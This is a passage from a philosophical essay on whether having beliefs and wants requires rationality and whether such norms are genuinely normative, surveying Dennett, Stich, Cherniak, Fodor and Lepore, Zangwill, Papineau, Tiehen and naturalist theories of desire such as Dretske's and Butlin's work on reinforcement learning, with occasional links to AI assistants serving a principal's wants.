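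This account undermines the 1971 argument. If bars with a quarter of the dots wrong are still a real pattern, and someone who bets on them will do better than chance, then a creature that misses a quarter of the conclusions it should draw can still have beliefs worth attributing. Dennett also accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and that both may win their bets. He had already written in *True Believers* that when people deceive or contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe or want. If there is no such fact about a principal, an assistant could not discover exactly what they want by studying them for longer.

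### Stich's dilemma

Stephen Stich objects that in ordinary talk about beliefs we easily explain mistakes that Dennett's theory makes unintelligible. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we look for some unexpected belief or desire before we question the person's rationality. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich first thinks that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. He doesn't suspect him of believing that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or of wanting to cheat him. Similarly, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window, and a man with a painful allergy to chocolate might want a chocolate bar, buy it and gobble it down. If having beliefs and wants required ideal rationality, none of these explanations would make sense.

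Closure also has absurd consequences for blame. Stich's safety engineer, Oscar, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a danger sign, but nobody could have known that they entailed it until a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem six months later. Closure implies that Oscar believed the equation all along, but any sensible board of inquiry would accept that he didn't. Otto, a more junior employee, had to memorise an instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashed. He can't expect the board to excuse him if he says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light but that evacuating never occurred to him. The inference Otto missed is obvious enough that we expect people to make it, unlike one that depends on an unproved theorem.

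Dennett could retreat from ideal rationality to whatever reasoning natural selection has produced. Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, but Stich points out that logic and decision theory would no longer help us work out what they ought to believe. Selection can favour error, since an animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poisonous may have many false beliefs but a good chance of surviving. To find out what it "ought" to believe, we would have to study its body, its surroundings and its history, which is the work the intentional stance was meant to spare us. Stich also doubts that anyone knows what the "ought" means outside a few special cases. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right or only that there is food there.

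Between these extremes is what Stich calls the "soft line", a standard that is lower than the ideal but still has to do with logic. Psychologists would describe reasoners with various limits of memory and inference, and find out which description best fits a given person. Dennett had scorned the idea of fixing a permitted level of error, comparing it to a rule that a chess game is legal if it contains no more than k illegal moves. Stich prefers the soft line to the ideal, but he would rather do without a norm altogether. On his account, to say that a man believes that p is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert p. We measure other people against ourselves, which explains why we understand familiar mistakes and struggle with outlandish ones.

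This alternative has trouble with beliefs that involve concepts the interpreter lacks. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction. The child may well think that his father has beliefs about it that the child couldn't express. He would be right, yet his father isn't in any state that would lead the child to say anything about the distinction. What a person can believe surely doesn't depend on what his interpreter can say.

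Stich's article first appeared in 1981, and Dennett's reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), directly followed it in the same journal volume. Dennett's other writings suggest two ways of dealing with the cases. One is to require believers to draw fewer conclusions. In *True Believers*, Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards, considering only the implications relevant to what the person is doing. But this doesn't help with Oscar, because his equation was highly relevant to what he was doing.

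Dennett's other reply is that where people are irrational, it is unclear what they believe. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives back 11 from a quarter. If we ask him, he may tell us that 25 minus 12 is 11, and then it is clear what he believes. Dennett has a stronger argument in a passage that Stich quotes, where he grants that we learn from experience how people tend to go wrong but insists that we add this knowledge to a normative framework. The boy, for example, takes the money, realises that he owes change and tries to give it. If he did none of this, we wouldn't attribute his behaviour to bad arithmetic.

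### Cherniak's minimal rationality

Christopher Cherniak tried to say how much rationality this background must contain. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, compares three conditions on having a set of beliefs and desires:

| Condition | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Everything that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires |
| Null | Nothing in particular, except perhaps assent to the sentences it believes |
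| Minimal | Some of the things that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires, but not necessarily all |

He argues for the minimal condition by elimination, starting from the fact that we predict people from their beliefs and desires. Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to rescue the photograph. The trick doesn't require an infallible opponent. The ideal condition would imply that nobody has any beliefs, because nobody can infer every consequence of a belief. Even a creature that could use the whole galaxy's resources until the heat death of the universe would fall short. If wanting required this much, no principal would want anything, and no AI system could be trying to do what its principal wanted.

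The null condition has the opposite fault. A man who lives below a dam might believe that it will break if it rains, believe that it is raining, and not want to drown. If he needn't draw any conclusion from this, knowing what he believes gives us no reason to expect him to flee or do anything else. That leaves the minimal condition. Cherniak adds that an agent must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, because a creature that moved at random would eventually do something that suited any beliefs we attributed to it. Valid but pointless reasoning isn't enough either. Someone who only ever inferred "p and p" from p, and then "p and p and p", would not qualify as a believer.

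Cherniak doesn't say how many actions or inferences count as "some". His condition is therefore easy to satisfy, and the boy, the astronaut and Oscar in Stich's cases all satisfy it. He argues in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983) that we can't properly judge how rational someone's actions are without a theory of memory, including how memory keeps beliefs in separate compartments. The astronaut, for instance, may have reasoned faultlessly from everything he had in mind at the time.

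Cherniak's argument by elimination has a gap, though, because he assumes that if an agent needn't be rational at all, its beliefs can't help us predict what it will do.

### Predicting without rationality

Fodor and Lepore reject this assumption. They distinguish four principles that Dennett might want: truth, coherence, closure and probity. Each is a claim about what must be the case, not just what usually is. Truth and coherence roughly match the two parts of Davidson's charity, and closure is the norm that Dennett applied to the mouse. Probity is the principle that a creature must mostly desire what would be good for it to have.

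Dennett supports truth and probity by appealing to natural selection. Fodor and Lepore answer that if selection has given us mostly true beliefs, this is a fact about our past, and epistemologists could refute scepticism with fossil evidence. It wouldn't follow that every possible creature with beliefs must have mostly true ones. Dennett sometimes seems to make this a matter of definition instead, as when he calls a false belief system "a conceptual impossibility". Fodor and Lepore reply that we may then have "shmeliefs" instead of beliefs. A shmelief has the same content as a belief and the same functional role (its typical causes and effects), but nothing in its definition requires shmeliefs to be mostly true. If most of ours turned out to be false, we would have to give up little more than the word "belief".

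This is a good reply to the truth principle, since the victim of an elaborate enough hoax could be wrong about nearly everything and still reason and act much as we do. It is less effective against coherence, because the functional role of a belief about rain includes the link with umbrellas that Davidson pointed out. States with the same role as beliefs would also have to fit together about as well as beliefs do. A defender of minimal rationality can therefore accept that we have shmeliefs and argue that having them requires minimal rationality too.

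Against closure, Fodor and Lepore point out that useful prediction doesn't require perfection. Suppose that a creature which believed p, and believed that if p then q, went on to believe q only 87 per cent of the time. We could still predict it fairly well. They also describe predictions that seem to need no assumption about rationality at all:

- A chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. His opponent can count on this without knowing what is wrong with the way he plans his moves.
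- The moon looks larger when people see it as being on the horizon. We can predict that it will look larger to a complete stranger, although psychologists aren't sure whether unconscious inference has anything to do with it.
- A newsboy reliably brings the paper. His customer expects tomorrow's copy because he intends to deliver it and people usually do what they intend. She has never asked whether delivering newspapers is the best use of his time.

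The knight fork is enough to show that closure is not a requirement. Dennett said that we would have no predictive power without it, but here we predict a player's move by expecting him to miss a consequence of what he believes. Dennett had noticed such cases. In a footnote that Stich quotes, he describes someone predicting that a player will forget all about a knight. He called this sort of prediction a loose hypothesis and thought that anyone who gave it rigorous support would end up restating it in terms of design or physics, but a player can still win a game of chess by relying on one.

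The examples are weaker evidence against a minimal requirement of rationality. The chess player can be fooled only if he knows how the pieces move and is trying to win. Fodor and Lepore foresee the reply that such predictions work only against a background of rationality, and say that somebody still needs to argue for it. The newsboy example does involve rationality, because doing what one intends is a form of coherence. The customer relies on that coherence even if she thinks of it simply as something people do. The moon illusion is the purest of the three examples, since there is nothing unreasonable about how the moon looks to someone. But it is one isolated regularity, and we would have little reason to attribute wants to a creature that had only illusions and never acted on what it saw.

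### The appeal to psychological laws

Fodor and Lepore think the examples can be generalised because they assume that laws can connect mental states. If a law connects being in mental state A with coming to be in state B, anyone who knows the law can predict B from A, however unreasonable the step. People could then be "as crazy as they like" and still be predictable. This requires laws about beliefs and wants as such, and Davidson denied that there are any strict laws of this kind. Fodor and Lepore object that he can't use his argument for that claim to defend charity, because the argument assumes charity. They also don't need strict laws, since they expect psychological laws to hold only other things being equal, as laws outside physics generally do. The argument from prediction therefore fails even if Davidson is right about strict laws.

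That still leaves Davidson's argument about what makes a state the particular belief it is. A woman's behaviour might follow laws that are perfectly reliable but senseless. Whenever she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry, she would lie down on the grass in the garden, and her other attitudes would be just as badly matched to her actions. Fodor and Lepore could call her crazy but predictable. But we would need a reason to say that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, rather than that she believes the sun is out and wants to sunbathe. If the reason is that rain causes this state, then causes can settle what someone believes without norms, and even Cherniak's minimum is unnecessary. If causes don't settle it by themselves, she needs some coherence to have beliefs and wants at all, though far less than Dennett first required.

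## Whether a standard of rationality is an "ought"

Even if nobody can have beliefs and wants without being at least a little coherent, it doesn't obviously follow that anybody ought to be coherent. A puddle counts as circular if the points on its edge are all about the same distance from its centre. No puddle is perfectly circular, and many aren't even close, but there is nothing wrong with a long, thin puddle. A bicycle wheel with a flat side fails the same standard, and it is not as it should be, because somebody wants to ride the bicycle.

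Timothy Schroeder's *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* relies on a distinction between a norm's scheme of categories, which sorts things, and its force-maker, which gives the norm its authority. For example, a vicar could go through the week's police reports and mark which commandment each crime broke. He thinks the commandments have authority because they come from God. If he lost his faith, he would stop believing in that force-maker, but he could still use the same categories to mark the reports just as accurately.

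Schroeder concludes that Davidson's theory of mind isn't normative, although most philosophers take it to be. This seems right about the argument from charity. Davidson's interpreter prefers an account on which the woman with the umbrella is mostly consistent and mostly right about the weather. An interpreter who thought that nobody had any obligation to be consistent could apply the same standard and choose the same account. Davidson might answer that an interpreter has to use his own standards of reasoning, which he can't regard as optional. But the vicar uses his own standards too, and what he writes on the reports is still a classification. Schroeder also sketches how someone might make Davidson's theory normative, so he thinks that an "ought" could be added to the theory, although it doesn't already contain one.

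### Wedgwood's argument and Rey's objections

Rey (2007), an opponent of normativism, defines it in *Resisting normativism in psychology* as the claim that any adequate theory of attitudes involves considerations of value that the natural sciences don't essentially involve. A biologist can find out whether fish sleep without evaluating the fish, but according to normativists, we can't find out whether a man *thinks* that fish sleep without making some judgement about how rational or good he is.

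Ralph Wedgwood defended normativism against Rey in the same volume. The argument of Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Certain principles of correctness and rationality apply to each concept and each kind of attitude, and these principles define it.
2. To have a concept, a thinker must be disposed to conform to the most basic of these principles, for instance by accepting certain simple inferences or by forming certain judgements in response to experience.
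3. These principles are normative.
4. So the nature of attitudes is normative.

The second step resembles Ludwig's point about what it takes to have the concept "and". A sceptic will want to reject the third. Philosophers of language have disputed a similar step, which Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss discuss in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing only if the thing is green. Paul Boghossian inferred that a speaker who means green by "green" therefore *ought* to apply it in this way. Glüer and Wikforss say that nobody can sensibly deny the claim about correctness, since words that mean something have conditions for correct use. But calling a use "correct" may only classify it, as calling a puddle "circular" classifies the puddle. Likewise, a belief is correct if it is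 true, but we need a further reason to think that anyone is obliged to have correct beliefs.

Rey challenges the argument differently, pointing out that there is no unified account of the rational standards that are supposed to define attitudes. He also argues that psychologists attribute attitudes to explain many things that don't presuppose rationality, including systematic fallacies, brute bodily responses, and actions that are neither rational nor irrational. For example, a man's anger at his absent brother might explain why he kicks a chair, even though the kick isn't a means to anything he wants. Much of the mind also works in modules that don't draw on the rest of what a person knows, which is why optical illusions persist after someone explains them to us. Rey thinks the connections that impress normativists are conceptual and belong to a theory of what words mean, and that a person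 can have a concept and still reason badly with it.

Wedgwood argues that normativism is compatible with widespread irrationality because the dispositions in his second step hold only other things being equal. A vase is fragile even if it is always packed in straw and never breaks. In the same way, a person can be disposed to draw a conclusion but fail to draw it because something interferes, so experiments in which people reason badly don't show that the disposition is missing. Similarly, Wedgwood says that philosophers who reject a law of logic on theoretical grounds usually remain disposed to reason well in general and depart from the law only where their theory requires it.

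This answer is fair if we can tell a blocked disposition from an absent one. We can take the vase out of the straw, and an experimenter can give a person more time, or put the same problem in familiar terms, and see whether the answers improve. But Wedgwood's reply defends only the second step. The vase is disposed to break even though nobody thinks it ought to, so a disposition alone doesn't establish an "ought".

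### Whether the norm or the attitude comes first

Normativists also disagree about whether norms explain content or content explains norms. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish norms that determine content from norms that content engenders. If norms determine content, a state is the belief that it is raining because certain norms apply to it, much as moving a king two squares counts as castling only because of the rules of chess. If content engenders norms, the norms apply to the state because it is the belief that it is raining, much as a woman has duties to her daughter because she is her mother.

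Nick Zangwill has held both kinds of view. Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, defends Normative Essentialism, the thesis that an attitude would not be the attitude it is without certain normative properties. For example, it is essential to wanting something that the want makes it rational to intend it, and essential to seeming to see a dagger that this makes it rational to believe a dagger is there. Such reasons can be outweighed, as they would be for someone who knew he was hallucinating. These norms are "horizontal", meaning that they concern only how a person's attitudes bear on one another. Zangwill sets aside "vertical" norms, such as a supposed duty to believe what is true.

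On the strong version of the thesis, which Zangwill once accepted, having an attitude is the same thing as being subject to the norms. He gave it up because we ordinarily think that people are subject to rational requirements *because of* what they believe and want, and nothing can hold because of itself. On the weak version, an attitude has its own nature, and it is essential to the attitude that this nature gives rise to the norms. Zangwill accepts that on this version the nature itself is not normative, and neither is a judgement about what someone believes or wants.

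That is a large concession. If the weak version is right, an engineer who says that a system is trying to do what its principal wants is describing the system. The description may imply something about what the system ought to do, but she doesn't have to settle that first. A naturalist could accept nearly all of this and offer to say what the underlying nature is.

Zangwill also disagrees with Wedgwood about dispositions. He holds that a person can be subject to a norm without being disposed to obey it, just as burglars have a duty not to steal but no inclination to comply. Psychologists could therefore find any amount of irrationality without counting against his view. But if the norms imply nothing about how people will behave, they can't help us find out what people believe. Zangwill can say that the woman who lies down on the grass when she wants to stay dry is violating the norms that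 come with her attitudes, but he can't use those norms to show that she has the attitudes and isn't just sunbathing.

Whether an "ought" follows from attitudes at all is also disputable. Hume famously claimed that no normative conclusion follows from non-normative premises. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen objected that Zangwill's view violates this principle, and Zangwill replies that the principle is true of morality but false of rationality. If a man is angry with someone he doesn't believe has wronged him, we can deduce that he is irrational. If he wills an end and believes that something is a means to it, we can deduce that he rationally ought to will the means, other things being equal.

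The first deduction looks valid, but it may simply be a classification. We can deduce from a puddle's measurements that it isn't circular, because "circular" names a category and the measurements determine what belongs in it. If "irrational" names a category too, the deduction doesn't violate Hume's law. Zangwill needs the word to imply a real "ought", which is the point in dispute.

The second deduction does have an "ought" in its conclusion, but it depends on how we read the norm of means to ends. Glüer and Wikforss set out two forms that any conditional requirement can take:

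- Wide scope: you ought to see to it that (if you intend the end, you intend the means).
- Narrow scope: if you intend the end, you ought to intend the means.

A burglar who intends to steal some silver, and can reach it only by breaking a window, can satisfy the wide-scope norm by giving up the burglary. Under the narrow-scope norm, he ought to intend to break the window. Zangwill's deduction requires the narrow-scope norm, although he can add that the "ought" is merely a rational one and that the duty not to steal outweighs it. Most people would probably find the wide-scope norm more natural, and it fits the earlier observation that rationality norms don't specify how to repair an incoherence. But under that norm, we can't deduce from the burglar's attitudes that he ought to break the window, only that his attitudes clash if he won't. It is still open whether he has any reason to mind the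 clash.

### Explaining people who reason badly

Davidson, Dennett and others have claimed that we can't explain a person's action by her attitudes without finding her rational. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff 2008) states this claim as a requirement to make the agent "as rational as possible", and gives three explanations that succeed without meeting it.

In the first, psychologists show people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the supposed rule is that a card with an A has an even number on its back. When asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule, many people choose only the A. They should also turn over the 3, because an A on its back would break the rule. We can explain the choice by supposing that they infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p", but don't infer "not p" from "if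 p, then q" and "not q".

The second case is a wishful thinker who keeps denying what she can plainly see. She makes sense once we learn that she believes that if p then q, badly wants q to be false, and concludes that p is false. The third case comes from historical statistics about southern Germany, where mothers in some places hardly ever breastfed because of long-established custom. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Villagers could have compared their own infant deaths with those of the next village. The best explanation seems to be that most of them did what the people around them did.

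Grüne-Yanoff proposes replacing the rationality requirement with a weaker one, that an explanation need only be intelligible. It must show how the agent got from her attitudes to her intention by some general rule of inference, good or bad, and the rule mustn't license every conclusion. He illustrates the last condition with "tonk", a joke connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior. We may infer "p tonk q" from "p", and "q" from "p tonk q". Anyone who reasoned with tonk could get from any belief to any other, so the explanation would fit whatever they did and therefore explain nothing.

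This requirement contains norms, but they apply to the person giving the explanation. She should construct a theory that rules something out, as a geologist should. Norms of rationality apply to the person whose action she is explaining, and would apply even if nobody tried to explain it. Grüne-Yanoff thinks normativists have confused these two kinds of norms.

Grüne-Yanoff considers a defence by G. F. Schueler, who argues that to act for a reason, one must think that the reason supports the action, so explaining an action always attributes to the agent some view about what she should do. Grüne-Yanoff gives two answers. First, people often act on wants they aren't aware of. Hans, for example, has elegant table manners because he would like to seem sophisticated, but he has never thought of this as his reason. Second, when someone does think she has a good reason, that is a fact about her,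 which we can report without agreeing that the reason is good.

Like the example of the chess player who falls for knight forks, the cases refute the requirement to make people out to be as rational as possible, but they don't refute the requirement of minimal rationality. Grüne-Yanoff himself says that we can't meaningfully attribute to anyone the belief that A and the belief that not A at the same time. So he accepts a standard of coherence for attitudes but denies that giving an explanation means endorsing it. Schroeder's distinction allows this combination.

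### Where an "ought" could come from

Still, we naturally say that the woman who hates getting wet ought to take her umbrella. David Papineau tries to explain such statements without treating norms as part of the attitudes themselves. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he argues that norms for forming beliefs all derive from moral or personal values, especially the value people place on truth. If you want the truth, or have a moral duty to find it, you ought to reason in ways that reliably lead to it. This "ought" is like the one in "you ought to tune your car well, if you want it to go fast", which nobody takes to show that norms are part of the nature of cars.

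Papineau's best evidence is people who wouldn't benefit from knowing the truth. An elderly man knows that he would be upset to learn his real chances of developing cancer, so he avoids finding out. A teenager reads that people with an inflated opinion of themselves are happier and more successful, and goes looking for flattering evidence. Papineau doesn't see that either is doing anything wrong. Most of us have good reason to want true beliefs about matters that affect what we do, because they help us get what we want. But if the old man can do nothing about cancer, his belief about it won't lead him to act foolishly. A philosopher who thinks norms of truth are part of belief itself must say that he is still violating a requirement, even if other considerations outweigh it. Papineau finds no good account of where such a requirement would get its force.

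Zangwill could agree about the old man, because the case concerns truth and his norms concern coherence. The old man is coherent, since he wants peace of mind and takes effective means to it. But Papineau's method extends easily to coherence. If the woman wants to stay dry, that want already gives her a reason to take the umbrella, and a second requirement to take it, built into the nature of wanting, seems unnecessary. Papineau calls this a doubling of norms and thinks it counts against normativism in general. Contradictory beliefs matter to anyone who cares about truth, because at least one of them must be false. But if someone has contradictory beliefs about who played the drums on an old record, and it makes no difference to her or anyone else, it isn't obvious that she has any reason to sort them out.

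This explains some "oughts" by means of others, so it doesn't eliminate them. Papineau first thought that "you ought to tune the car" followed from the facts that you want it to go fast and that tuning is necessary for this. John Broome persuaded him that only the conditional "you ought, if you want the car to go fast, to tune it" follows, and naturalists still have to explain the "ought" in that. Papineau answers that everybody has this problem, whether they are talking about beliefs or about cars. He also warns naturalists against trying to get an "ought" from natural selection. He explains the content of beliefs by what selection designed them to do, but he denies that anything ought to do what selection designed it for. For example, our knuckles may well have evolved for hitting people, but that doesn't mean we ought to hit people with them.

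### The argument from Bayesian cognitive science

None of the arguments for normativism so far has relied on experiments, and Rey complained that normativists neglect them. Justin Tiehen tries to meet the complaint in *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind*. He starts from the success of psychological models in which people revise their degrees of belief by Bayes' theorem:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

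Here P(h) is how probable someone considers a hypothesis h before seeing the evidence e, and P(h | e) is how probable she should consider it afterwards. Suppose the woman gives rain a 30 per cent chance and then sees dark clouds, which she expects on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones. Her confidence in rain should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent.

Psychologists usually offer these models as accounts of what the mind computes, and leave open which procedure it uses. One of Tiehen's main examples is John Anderson's model of how people sort things into categories. It correctly predicts that people are more likely to put a cartoon face in a group the closer the face is to the group's average. But it fails to predict that people group items differently depending on the order in which they see them. Order would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian. Adam Sanborn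 and colleagues kept Anderson's model and looked for a procedure that approximates it. They found one, called a particle filter, that makes roughly the same mistakes as people. Another procedure, which Anderson himself proposed, is more sensitive to order than people are.

Tiehen draws a conclusion about what belief is. He divides the causal powers of a belief into rational, irrational and arational ones (R, I and A), according to whether exercising them satisfies a norm, violates one or does neither. Two creatures might have the same degree of belief with these powers:

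- Creature 1: {1R, 2R, 3I, 4I, 5A, 6A}
- Creature 2: {1R, 2R, 38I, 45I, 51A, 64A}

The irrational power 3I might be the tendency to let order affect one's judgement, and 5A might be the time it takes to reach a conclusion. Both depend on the procedure each creature uses. The two creatures share only the rational powers 1R and 2R, and Tiehen argues that these shared powers make both states the same belief. An artificial intelligence with none of our biases, or with peculiar ones of its own, could therefore believe what we believe, but a being with hardly any of the rational powers could not. On Tiehen's view, a creature needs enough of these powers, but not all of them.

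He treats anchoring the same way. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a roulette wheel stop and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 45 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25 per cent among those who saw it stop at 10. Falk Lieder and colleagues have shown that a procedure that approximates Bayesian inference by sampling can produce much of this effect. If people use such a procedure, anchoring is evidence about how they make estimates rather than about the nature of belief.

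Tiehen admits that his argument depends on what psychologists find. Eric Mandelbaum points to experiments in which people became *more* confident of a belief after seeing evidence against it, and suggests that the mind has a kind of immune system that protects cherished convictions. Tiehen accepts that if such self-protection is part of how belief properly works, we have reason to reject his normativism.

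Even if the psychology turns out as Tiehen hopes, his argument still concerns only the scheme of categories in Schroeder's distinction. It supports the claim that the powers essential to belief are the ones that Bayesian theory sorts as rational, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to exercise them. Tiehen assumes that the correct norms of reasoning are Bayesian and, in a note, that rationality is "genuinely normative". He also grants David Danks's point that someone could accept the psychological models while rejecting Bayesian theory as an account of how people should reason. Such a person would sort the powers into the same groups without thinking that people ought to exercise any of them.

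Tiehen imagines a Martian who can predict the behavior of every particle but is blind to normativity, and therefore can't see what 1R and 2R have in common. But both conform to Bayes' theorem and the rest of the theory, which the Martian could check with arithmetic. She would miss the pattern only if she had never thought of the theorem. So the argument gives the constitutive reading, which had lacked empirical support, some support of that kind, but it adds nothing to the case for the normative reading. It also covers only degrees of belief. Tiehen includes norms of decision in his theory of rationality, but he doesn't offer a similar account of wanting.

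### Wants without normative facts

Some philosophers think that there are no normative facts of any kind. If normativism is true, their position has a surprising consequence:

1. Anyone who wants something is subject to a norm of rationality.
2. Nobody is subject to any norm.
3. So nobody wants anything.

Zangwill recognises that denying all normative truths would lead to the conclusion that nobody has wants, beliefs or intentions. Christiano's H would not want oranges, and no assistant could try to do what H wanted. Philosophers call this conclusion eliminativism about attitudes. Paul Churchland argued for it differently, on the grounds that everyday psychology is a poor theory of what causes behaviour. Zangwill thinks such evidence is irrelevant, because we attribute attitudes mainly to help us deliberate. Someone alone on a desert island would have nobody else's behaviour to predict, but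 she would still need to think about what to conclude from her beliefs.

A philosopher who wants to avoid the conclusion might say that calling an attitude rational expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than stating a fact. Zangwill objects that this explains normative talk in terms of approval, which is itself an attitude, so if normativism is true, approval comes with norms of its own. His objection is strongest if we assume the strong version of his thesis. On the weak version, approval has a non-normative nature, and it isn't clear why the explanation couldn't begin there.

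Zangwill then argues that eliminativism refutes itself. An older version of the charge was that the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs. Churchland answered that this begs the question, like telling someone who denies that life depends on a vital spirit that he must be dead because he admits to having none. Zangwill's version concerns what a person can think about herself. To reason her way to eliminativism, she has to take herself to have reason to accept it, but if it is true, nobody has reason to accept anything. She might think that nothing was rational for anybody else, but she can't coherently think, "It is rational for me to think that nothing is rational".

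This is a problem for anyone who defends the position by argument, but it doesn't show that the position is false. If there are no normative facts, believing that there are none is not rational either, which is unwelcome but not contradictory. Zangwill compares his argument to Descartes's, but "I do not exist" is false whenever anyone thinks it, whereas "Nobody ought to believe anything" could be true even if everybody believed the opposite.

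A more useful reply is to deny the first premise. The sceptic can say that her conclusion is rational in the sorting sense, because it follows from her premises and she reached them by methods that usually lead to true beliefs. She doesn't have to add that anybody ought to accept it. Churchland once suggested that he could keep notions like justification while giving up everyday psychology. Zangwill objects that justification just is the norm that a person's beliefs and experiences impose on her. But this is Normative Essentialism again, which his article explicitly assumes and doesn't try to prove. The objection therefore makes normative facts hard to deny for someone who already accepts Normative Essentialism, but gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

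Perhaps nobody can deliberate without treating some considerations as binding. Even so, treating them as binding is a psychological fact, as Grüne-Yanoff said of the person who thinks she has a good reason. Papineau makes a similar point about language, that people must accept a rule to say only what is true in order to make assertions, but the rule doesn't have to be correct. A sceptic could hold that everyone who deliberates accepts norms and is mistaken to do so. She could still say that H wants oranges and that the assistant is trying to do what H wants. She would only have to stop saying that the assistant ought to buy them, given its aim.

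## Naturalist accounts of wanting and intending

According to the weak version of Zangwill's thesis, a want has a nature of its own, from which the norms follow. Naturalists try to say what that nature is. If one of them is right, an observer could discover what someone wants from facts about causes or history, without looking for the interpretation that makes the person seem most reasonable.

Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, and learn which café serves a good cup. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts naturalist theories by whether they treat action, pleasure or learning from reward as essential to wanting. Only a creature with feelings could satisfy a pleasure theory, so the action and learning theories matter more for machines.

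### Wants as causes of action

On the simplest theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the common objection that a woman who tends to stutter would then want to stutter. Many defenders therefore add beliefs to the theory, so that a creature wants p if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring p about. On this view, Janet can want a mango while sitting at home, because she would get one if the shop were nearer. Pettit (1998) observes in *Desire* that such an account defines desire by its role alongside belief, not by a particular feeling.

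This definition includes the norm of taking the means to one's ends, in the form of a tendency. If the woman who lies down on the grass whenever she believes it is raining doesn't believe that lying there will keep her dry, the theory gives us no reason to say she does it because she wants to stay dry. A creature with no tendency to do what it believed would help it get p couldn't want p, which is close to Cherniak's minimal condition. A naturalist can accept this and still deny that any "ought" is involved, because a want is here only a disposition, like the vase's fragility.

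A more serious difficulty is that the definition takes beliefs for granted. The woman's disposition to take her umbrella still fits with wanting to get soaked, if she believes that umbrellas make people wetter. The naturalist can exclude this interpretation only by preferring the more reasonable pair of attitudes, which is charity, or by finding an independent fact that settles what she believes.

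Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player also suggests that present dispositions aren't enough. The player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the thought makes her so nervous that she tends to serve that way. By the definition, she wants to double-fault. Some naturalists answer that a want must have the function of producing what would satisfy it, and that her belief doesn't have the function of making her double-fault. They identify functions by looking at a creature's past.

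### Learning from reward

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that the relevant past was a history of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
2. While exploring, the bird pecks at some pellets and finds them palatable.
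3. This reward connects the visual state to pecking, partly because the state occurs when pellets are there.

Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and makes the bird peck because of what it represents. He also holds that a creature's desires determine which outcomes drive this kind of learning. On this view, the bird wants food because getting food strengthens the behavior that led to it. If someone later scatters red beads, the bird will mistake them for pellets and peck at them. Identifying this mistake doesn't require judging what it would be reasonable for a bird to think.

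Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. It developed inner states that go with pictures of pandas, and these came to cause the answer "panda", but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. A system that learns by reinforcement is different because its outputs affect what it encounters next, and it receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer. One such system learned to play Atari games by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusted its estimate in the direction of this error:

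R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the robot's estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot must open a door, which gives no reward, to reach an orange, which gives a reward of 1. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error completely. After it first takes the orange, its estimate for that action is 1. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 0.9, and it has come to open the door for the sake of the orange.

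Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, with goals of its own, only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this sort of instrumental value. The learning rule thus contains the norm of taking the means to one's ends, but as a calculation. A robot can apply the rule and still end up with poor habits. Butlin also says that having a goal in this sense differs from having a goal in mind when one acts, so it falls short of an intention, which involves having settled on doing something. The R-Max algorithm comes closer to intending because it compares sequences of actions in advance and picks the first action of the best one, but the procedure doesn't commit it to the rest of the sequence.

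Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's suggestion into a theory of desire, on which to want p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. A gardener wants her tomatoes to ripen if seeing a red one strengthens the habits that led to it, such as watering in the evening. Schroeder argues from neuroscience that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is a common cause of the actions and pleasures we associate with desire, and that the reward system's own output is a form of unconscious learning.

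This theory requires less rationality than any other discussed here. The gardener could want ripe tomatoes without even tending to do what she believed would ripen them, as long as her learning worked in the right way. The theory also implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have wants, which many people will find hard to accept. And because it relies on representations of p, it needs a separate theory of what representations are about.

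### Selected functions

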